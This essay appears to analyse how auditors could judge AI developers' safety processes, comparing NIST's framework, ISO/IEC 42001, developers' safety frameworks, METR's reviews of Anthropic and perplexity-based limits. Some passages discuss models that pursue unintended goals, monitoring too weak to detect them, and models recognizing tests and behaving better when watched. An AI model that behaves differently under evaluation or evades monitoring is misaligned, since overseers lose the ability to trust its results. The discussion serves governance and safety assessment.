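Suppose a developer wants to make sure that its new model will not help anyone make a dangerous pathogen. The most relevant part of NIST's framework is probably MEASURE 2.6. It calls on the developer to evaluate the system regularly for safety risks, and to demonstrate that the system is safe to deploy, that the remaining risk is within the developer's tolerance and that the system can fail safely. ISO's control A.6.2.4 requires the developer to define and document "verification and validation measures" and criteria for using them. Verification checks that the system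 meets its specification, and validation checks that it suits its intended use.

Neither document comes with a list of acceptable evidence, so the table shows what a careful auditor might reasonably ask for.

| | NIST's MEASURE 2.6 | ISO's A.6.2.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence to accept | A risk tolerance written before the tests; dated results for the version the developer plans to release; a trial of what happens when a safeguard breaks down | A test plan with release criteria; reasons for the choice of test questions; dated results; a record of who compared them with the criteria |
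| Clear failure | No new tests after a major change to the model; a result outside the tolerance; a tolerance loosened after the results came in | No written criteria; a plan that nobody carried out |
| Still a matter of judgment | Whether the tolerance was strict enough and the tests hard enough | Whether the criteria were strict enough and the tests hard enough |

An auditor could report a nonconformity under ISO/IEC 42001 if a company documented its tests but never ran them. Control A.6.2.4 by itself requires only documents, but the standard's clause on operation requires the company to implement the controls it has chosen.

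The result can depend on the remaining judgment. Suppose two developers each make 1,000 attempts to get dangerous instructions from their models, and each model gives useful help 20 times. The first developer had set a limit of 1%, or 10 answers, and the second a limit of 3%, or 30. Although the models performed equally well, only the second developer met its own criterion.

Even the first developer might keep its conformity with the ISO standard. Under the guidance for A.6.2.4, a company whose system misses the criteria should reconsider or manage the deficiencies, which it may do by revisiting the system's intended use or performance requirements. The guidance does not require the company to cancel the release. A separate control, A.6.2.5, requires it to meet "appropriate requirements" before deployment, but the company again decides what they are. This kind of audit could reward lenient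 limits, since a stricter limit gives the auditor more chances to find a failure. The same weakness affects the risk tolerances that federal agencies set for themselves under the GAO's Green Book.

### The case for using them

The strongest practical argument for using them as criteria is that both documents exist and people already know how to work with them. COSO took three years to write its first framework, and AI developers release new models much faster than that. An auditor using ISO/IEC 42001 could already check for three of its 38 controls: a process for staff to report concerns, logs kept while systems are in use, and a plan for telling users about incidents. A developer that lacked all three would have a serious problem whatever its tolerance for risk.

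NIST's drafting process was also more open than COSO's. The agency issued a formal request for information, held three workshops and took comments on a concept paper and two drafts. It published the comments, whereas COSO's 2005 plan for its small-company guidance let commenters keep theirs private. NIST's framework is also free, so anyone can look up the criteria an auditor used.

The SEC requires a framework to be "recognized" as well as suitable, and the IMA's experience shows how hard recognition is to achieve. ISO/IEC 42001 already has much of it. iTeh Standards' *Information technology*, a listing for the standard's Slovenian edition, records that the European standards body CEN approved the text without changes in March 2026. The national standards bodies of 34 countries then had to adopt it by September. Companies remain free to ignore the standard, but many of the people an auditor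 would deal with are likely to know it. The listing also names BSI, Bureau Veritas and DNV as accredited certifiers.

An auditor could also use the two documents together, using NIST's subcategories as a list of subjects to consider and ISO's requirements to decide which records should exist. ISO/IEC 42001 refers readers to NIST's framework for a description of the roles different organizations play in an AI system's life cycle.

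### The case against

Neither the NIST framework nor ISO/IEC 42001 sets a pass mark for safety. NIST lets each organization set its own risk tolerance. ISO/IEC 42001 requires "designated management" to approve the risks that remain after the company has applied its controls, so the people who want to release a model may also be the ones who decide it is safe enough. Neither document limits that decision as the SEC's rule on material weaknesses limits managers who use COSO's framework.

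Both documents can apply to catastrophic risks, although neither was written mainly with catastrophes in mind. Under NIST's framework, an organization that finds catastrophic risks should safely stop developing or deploying the system until it can manage them sufficiently. Under ISO/IEC 42001, a company must consider the effects of "foreseeable misuse" on societies, and a leading developer that ignored the misuse of its models to make weapons would have trouble defending its assessment.

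Still, neither document gives an auditor much help in recognizing such a risk. None of ISO's 38 controls requires a test for a particular dangerous ability. The ISO guidance on testing gives the examples of blurred images in computer vision and background noise in speech recognition. Its guidance on monitoring suggests setting a target for the F1 score, a measure that combines how often a system raises false alarms with how often it misses real cases. Such measures suit a system that makes many small mistakes better than one where a single mistake could be disastrous. For example, a filter that blocks 99.9% of dangerous requests would still let 1,000 through if people made a million of them.

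An expert auditor could interpret the general requirement to assess effects on society as a duty to test for dangerous abilities. Another auditor could accept a one-page assessment that only mentions those abilities. Both interpretations fit the text, so how far investors, regulators and the public could rely on an audit would depend on which auditor the developer hired.

Because of these objections, neither document alone can support the conclusion that a developer's models are safe enough. The objections are much weaker against a more modest conclusion, such as that the developer has a working system for finding risks and handling the ones it finds. An auditor could reach that conclusion fairly consistently using ISO/IEC 42001, as long as the report stated the scope and the developer's own risk criteria.

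### How a certificate differs from an attestation opinion

Companies normally use ISO/IEC 42001 to obtain a certificate, which a certifier issues after examining the management system and finding that it meets the requirements. In July 2025, ISO published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets extra rules for these certifiers (ISO, 2025). According to BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), the extra rules were necessary because this was a "new certification market".

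Some of the rules for certifiers resemble those for financial auditors. The final draft of ISO/IEC 42006 prohibits certifiers from advising their clients on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management, and from carrying out the clients' internal audits. The audit team must also understand AI techniques and the client's line of business, though no one member needs all the skills. Certifiers must have insurance or similar cover in proportion to their clients' revenue.

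A certificate nevertheless gives a reader less than an attestation opinion would:

- The certifier confirms that the *management system* meets the standard. It does not give an opinion on whether any model is safe. An attestation practitioner can report on whatever subject the parties specify, including test results for a particular model, if suitable criteria exist.
- A company that fails to qualify simply has no certificate, and outsiders cannot tell it apart from a company that never applied. Under Section 404, an auditor who finds a material weakness at year-end must publish an adverse opinion.
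- A certificate stays in force while the certifier carries out periodic surveillance audits, and the certifier can suspend or withdraw it. The opinion on a company's financial controls applies to one date, so a reader knows exactly when the auditor thought they were effective.

A company could also hire an attestation practitioner to report on whether it meets ISO/IEC 42001. The report might describe the work and its limits more fully than a certificate does, but the practitioner would still measure the company against criteria it had largely set for itself.

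Preparing for certification also tends to produce checklists, as critics feared COSO's guidance would. ISOQAR's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Gap Analysis* (2025), a certifier's worksheet, has "yes" and "no" columns for each control. ISOQAR warns that answering yes to everything does not guarantee a certificate. This caution is sensible because a company can have an AI policy that nobody follows.

### Which developers hold a certificate

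Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025, according to the AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)*, an unsigned reference site. The handbook calls this certificate the first, but Amazon Web Services had announced one in November 2024. IBM later obtained one for its Granite language models, according to the handbook.

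Amazon's certificate shows how narrow the coverage can be. It initially covered four services: Bedrock, which gives customers access to models from Amazon and other developers; Q Business, an office assistant; a tool that extracts text from documents; and a tool that transcribes speech. The certificate could reasonably give a customer some assurance when buying one of those services, but it would provide little information about how Amazon tests a new model for dangerous abilities before anyone outside the company can use it.

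The first certificates also came before ISO/IEC 42006, which sets rules on auditors' competence and independence. Anthropic's certifier did its original audit at least six months before the final version appeared, although general rules for certifiers already applied. Later surveillance audits may have followed the newer standard.

To know what a developer's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers, a reader needs both the certificate, which should state the scope, and the statement of applicability, which lists the controls the developer chose and its reasons for excluding others. The standard requires a company to make its chosen controls available to interested parties only "as appropriate", so outsiders may never see the list. Without it, they cannot tell whether the certifier checked anything the developer promised in its own safety framework, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities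 before release.

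## Criteria for auditing AI developers' safety processes

A developer's safety framework is its published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. The developer's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may not cover any of the promises in that framework. An auditor could use those promises as the criteria. The alternatives are to write an outside standard for severe risks or to rely on expert review without fixed criteria.

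### The developer's own framework

By December 2025, twelve developers had published safety frameworks. These policies generally name dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and set thresholds at which the developer will add safeguards or pause.

The best argument for auditing a developer against its own safety policy is that the developer has already accepted it. The developer cannot easily complain that the policy is unreasonable or does not suit its business, and a broken promise is easier to prove than a general lack of care. Yet in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) found little evidence that outside assurance covers compliance with safety frameworks. Developers mostly commission tests of particular models and obtain security certificates.

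The main objection is that a developer can lower the standard before the audit. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports two such complaints from Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate. Calvin said the third version of Anthropic's framework had dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk. He also said Anthropic had added a weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding provisions on models it uses internally. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended both changes as necessary for flexibility.

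Amodei has a point, because a threshold written before anyone has seen the ability may measure the wrong thing. Anthropic also discloses some of its changes, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. But if auditors always used the latest version, a company could avoid a bad verdict by rewriting the promise it was about to break. Auditors could prevent this by using the version in force when the audit period began and reporting any later loosening.

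Even if the text did not change, auditors could agree on only part of a typical commitment. For example, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets a threshold for AI that automates AI research, and the company assesses its models against that threshold in periodic Risk Reports. The table divides this commitment into questions an auditor might ask.

| Question | Would two auditors agree? |
|---|---|
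| Did Anthropic test the model before its staff began using it? | Yes, if the test results and the first use both have reliable dates. |
| Did it apply the threshold in force at the time? | Yes, if it keeps dated versions of its policy. |
| Did it count the answers to its staff survey correctly? | Yes, because they could count the answers again. |
| Had AI doubled the pace of the company's research? | Perhaps not. They might measure research differently. |
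| Were the safeguards adequate? | Probably not, unless someone had first defined "adequate". |

Numerical estimates have not settled the question about the pace of research, because so much depends on which indicator to trust. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's public report in August 2026 put the speedup from AI at less than double, but the private version was less certain and called it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

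### What the frameworks promise

The most detailed comparison of safety frameworks suggests that many commitments are too vague to audit even at this level. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve frameworks on each criterion would have scored 54%.

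Commitments on auditing were especially weak. Seven of the twelve developers scored 0% for involving internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also 0%. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development, so an auditor cannot show that a company broke those commitments.

Some promised reviews also covered only procedure. The 2025 version of Anthropic's policy called for an outside review, roughly once a year, of whether the company had followed its main procedural commitments. The review would not cover substantive outcomes. Reviewers could answer the first three questions in the table fairly reliably this way, but a reader might wrongly take a good result to mean that the safeguards were adequate.

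Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings depend on judgment. They scored whether a framework contained a commitment, without assessing its quality or checking whether the company kept it. They published their reasoning and supporting quotations for all 780 scores, which is more than readers of a control audit see. A second team could therefore score the same texts independently and calculate how far the two teams agreed beyond chance. Correcting for chance matters because many of the scores are zeros, which would be easy to agree on.

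Even with perfect agreement, a score of 34% would not be enough to judge whether a developer is safe, because nobody has established what total a safe developer would need or whether strength in one area can make up for a zero in another. The proposals to score COSO's components have the same problem.

### An outside standard for severe risks

With an outside standard, a developer could not pass just by promising little. In the earlier example, two models gave dangerous help equally often, but one developer met its own limit and the other did not. A common limit would have given both the same result.

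Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, offer the fullest proposal for audits of this kind. Independent auditors with access to confidential information would examine the whole company, including its security, how it makes safety decisions and the models it uses only internally. The audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by AI systems, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

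Under the proposed criteria, auditors would compare a company's practices with its own stated policies, applicable regulations and industry best practices. They could also choose their own measures instead of accepting the ones the company prefers. Combining internal and external criteria is sensible because the company's policies supply detail that general rules lack, while the rules prevent the company from setting every limit itself.

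Brundage and colleagues also define four "AI Assurance Levels", which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves:

- **Level 1** is the best of current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for developers of the most capable systems.
- **Level 2** requires more access to confidential information and less reliance on the company's statements. They consider it a near-term goal for the leading developers.
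- **Levels 3 and 4** are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

Like COSO's reasonable assurance, the levels describe how sure the auditor is, not how strict the criteria are. An auditor with excellent access could be highly confident that a developer had met a weak standard.

The main objection to this approach is that much of the standard does not exist yet. "Best practice" for preventing a model from helping someone build a biological weapon may be whatever the leading companies happen to do, and Stelling and colleagues found that several developers already measure their risk relative to competitors. If all of them became less careful, the standard would drop too. Brundage and colleagues themselves worry that audits could become a "checkbox exercise" or fall behind the technology.

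Several of the proposal's 48 authors work for organizations that already assess AI developers, including METR and Apollo Research. These organizations could gain work from the proposal, as Coopers & Lybrand's successors did from COSO's framework. Such gains do not show that either set of criteria is biased.

### Expert review: METR and Anthropic's risk report

Expert reviewers without fixed criteria can investigate any danger they find, including one that nobody foresaw. METR's reviews of Anthropic show both the strength of this approach and how little of the work outsiders can check.

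*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that there was a low risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developer did not intend. The METR reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to the company's safeguards and training methods.

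They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of the report made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would conclude from the published material.

An earlier review was similarly divided. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk from automated research was very low, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed based only on the evidence in the company's report. Anthropic had inferred too much from a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

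This resembles an auditor giving a clean opinion on a company's accounts and an adverse opinion on its controls, since an answer can be correct even if the process that produced it is unreliable. A reviewer limited to a single yes-or-no verdict on Anthropic's report would have had to leave out one of the two judgments.

The main objection is that another expert could review the same material and disagree with METR without either being wrong. METR did not have to apply a fixed rule for how much weight to give limited capability, or for how good monitoring has to be. Readers must trust its judgment, and they cannot check it when much of the evidence is confidential.

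The extent of the secrecy is clearest in a third assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers", a reasonable concern given that the assessment described how the company speeds up its research. But METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers had a particular need to see it.

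Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that METR could be a check at all, arguing that it has too few staff, is too close to the company and has no authority that Anthropic cannot withdraw. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from reviewing Anthropic if it were subject to the independence rules for accountants.

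METR's willingness to criticize Anthropic publicly is some evidence against the charge that it is too close to the company, but it does not resolve the concern about authority. For the October review, METR worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR said none of its conclusions changed during the company's review of the text.

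The terms have since improved. A Japanese news report (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*) says that Anthropic that same month gave six METR staff nearly the same access to its systems as its own risk assessment team, and that Anthropic has no veto over their published risk analysis. Anthropic granted this access voluntarily, whereas a listed company cannot end its control audit just because it dislikes the auditor's opinion.

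### A precise measure that misses part of the risk

Some of these disagreements might disappear if all developers used a number measured in the same way. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Under his proposal, developers would agree on limits and not cross one until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough.

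A language model assigns a probability to each possible next fragment of text. If it gave probability *p* to the fragment that actually came next, its loss on that fragment is −ln(*p*), where ln is the natural logarithm. The model's loss is the average over a long text, and its perplexity is *e* raised to that average:

loss = average of −ln(*p*)

perplexity = *e*^loss

Suppose a model gave probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 to the two fragments that came next in a text. Its average loss, which is lower for better models, is about 1.39. Its perplexity is 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely fragments.

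Two people who test the same model on the same text should get almost exactly the same loss, so within one company the measure easily meets the SEC's requirement of reasonable consistency. Loss also tracks important changes in what models can do. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems once their loss fell to about 0.76.

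But developers measure loss after *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Much of a model's ability now comes from reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards good answers. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to OpenAI on the company's behalf on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the disclosure and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as a limit. The table gives some figures from his reply, as reproduced in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The last column is Anthropic's own index of overall capability.

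| OpenAI model | Loss after pretraining | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

If developers had agreed not to let loss fall below 0.89, the limit would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 scored 12 points higher for capability. It might also push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thought could be the more dangerous path. A company could also change its measured loss by altering its training data or the test format.

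Comparisons between companies are even harder, because each measures loss on its own private code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that models divide text into different fragments, which also changes the score. He notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, even though the later model was far more capable. He still considers the measure useful, especially for following one company's progress.

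A limit on loss could slow development even though it is incomplete. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* found that, among open-weight models (those anyone can download) with the same perplexity, capability rose about half as fast as it did among the best open-weight models overall. If this also held for the leading closed models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a limit would at most halve the pace of progress.

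In the SEC's terms, perplexity does well on consistency but badly on completeness, because it leaves out a factor that can change the conclusion. COSO's framework has almost the opposite problem. Pachocki seems to have expected the objection that perplexity is incomplete, because he proposed limits based on loss and other measurements. Kaplan would also combine several measurements, including how well a model can evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. These additions would make the criteria more complete, but METR's dispute over the figure of 1.97 suggests that the criteria would also become less precise.

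Perplexity also covers only the first half of Pachocki's rule. A developer could measure exactly when its model reached the limit, but someone would still have to decide whether the developer's monitoring was good enough to continue.

### What the law requires

Lawmakers have so far relied mainly on developers' own frameworks. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers internal use of their models. According to Stelling and colleagues, a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A company that fears a fine therefore has a reason to promise less or to make vaguer promises. SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but it does not require an outside audit.

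New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, follows a similar model. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Its main duties are due to begin on January 1, 2027.

The European Union's AI Act applies to companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risk on a very large scale. A company can show that it complies by signing a code of practice, under which it gives its framework to the EU's AI Office. The framework must meet the code's criteria for managing risk, so the company has less freedom over its content than in California. The code also requires the company to make someone responsible for assessing whether its risk management is adequate, and to report the results to its board or an equivalent body. Gomez and colleagues note that the company may decide whether employees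 or outsiders do this work.

The European arrangement resembles Britain's Turnbull guidance, under which directors reviewed their controls but did not have to publish a conclusion about whether they were effective. Unlike Section 404(b), none of the three laws requires an independent auditor to give a public opinion on whether the company's processes are effective, so the public may have to judge a developer's framework without one.

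### Which of COSO's lessons carry over

**A narrow objective** would make an AI audit more manageable, as it did when the SEC limited control audits to financial reporting. An AI audit could begin with one severe risk, such as a model that helps people make biological weapons, instead of covering weapons, addiction and data theft in a single verdict. It should still cover every part of the company where that risk arises. If it left out models in internal use, for example, thieves might steal a dangerous model that the auditor had never examined.

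Narrowing the objective would also make it easier to find qualified auditors, since few people understand biological weapons, computer security and corporate governance equally well. The drawback, as in financial reporting, would be the opinion's limited scope. The auditor would have to make very clear that a favorable opinion on biological risk did not mean the model was safe in other ways.

**The definition of failure** can be partly adapted for AI safety audits. The SEC's definition of a material weakness covers what could go wrong, whether or not it did. Under a similar rule, a developer might fail the audit if there were a reasonable possibility that a model above a stated threshold would operate without the required safeguards and that nobody would notice in time.

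Under that rule, an auditor would at least know what to examine. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests or answers. Two auditors could probably agree on when the gap began, which models it affected and whether another control covered them. If no other control did, they could reasonably call the gap a failure without proof that anyone had used it to make a weapon. But to judge its severity, they would need to know how much dangerous help could have got through and how much would matter.

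**A shared standard of evidence** carries over best to AI audits because it does not depend on knowing how much risk is acceptable. Under the PCAOB's rules, asking employees about a control is not enough evidence to conclude that it works. An auditor of an AI developer could likewise refuse to rely on a staff survey unless records or new tests supported it. METR's criticism of Anthropic's survey shows that reviewers already think this way, but each reviewer now decides how much evidence is enough.

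The standard would also have to specify how long evidence remains valid. Gomez and colleagues report that major AI models appear roughly every 110 days. They expect conclusions about a model's behavior to go out of date quickly, as people find new ways around its safeguards, but expect conclusions about a board's oversight to last longer. A yearly audit might therefore be frequent enough for the board's oversight but not for the model's behavior. Brundage and colleagues propose that findings lapse automatically when an important assumption behind them stops being true. This would be a useful addition to what COSO and the PCAOB have required.

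**Inspection of auditors** would be at least as valuable as it is in finance, because so much of the evidence is secret. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit modeled on the PCAOB, with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Its inspectors could read what a developer had removed from the public report and check whether it supported the auditor's conclusion. Research on control audits suggests that inspection matters, since audit firms issued more adverse opinions after inspectors criticized their work.

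Inspectors would still need written criteria to check audits against, at least for the evidence. The PCAOB's inspectors usually fault an auditor for breaking a specific rule in the auditing standard, for example by failing to test an important control. If an expert judged without such criteria that a developer's monitoring was good enough, an inspector could check that the expert had read the relevant files but could hardly call the judgment wrong.

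### What AI safety has in place of accounting rules

The analogy does not extend to what the controls are supposed to get right. In the hospital scanner example, management and the auditor could use accounting rules to decide what counted as an error, and materiality to decide how large an error had to be to matter.

Suppose a developer's classifier fails for a month, and the model answers 40 questions about growing a dangerous virus. An auditor can establish that the control failed and count the answers. But some answers may only repeat textbook material, while a single one may contain the step that an attacker could not have worked out alone. There is no general rule for deciding which answers are dangerous or how many are too many. The auditor could ask a biologist, but another biologist could reasonably disagree.

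Accountants can also learn from their mistakes more easily than auditors of AI developers can. Companies restate their accounts often enough for researchers to compare the errors with earlier opinions on the companies' controls. AI catastrophes would hopefully be rare, and even one could do unacceptable harm. Auditors could study smaller incidents and near misses, but a developer with no incidents might have good safeguards, weak models or good luck.

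An AI model may also recognize that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. A dishonest executive can hide evidence from a financial auditor, but invoices do not change when someone inspects them. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its risk assessment that models may recognize tests more often than it believes. Repeating a test provides some of the strongest evidence in a control audit, but it would be much less reassuring if the model recognized the test every time.

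Equivalents of accounting rules may be possible for particular risks. NIST's draft on measuring how much AI helps people is a first step, since auditors need a common measure of that help before anyone can set a limit on it. For now, METR's most favorable finding about Anthropic rests largely on the company's models being too weak to cause a catastrophe. That reason will become less convincing as the models improve, and the auditor will have to judge whether the safeguards are good enough.
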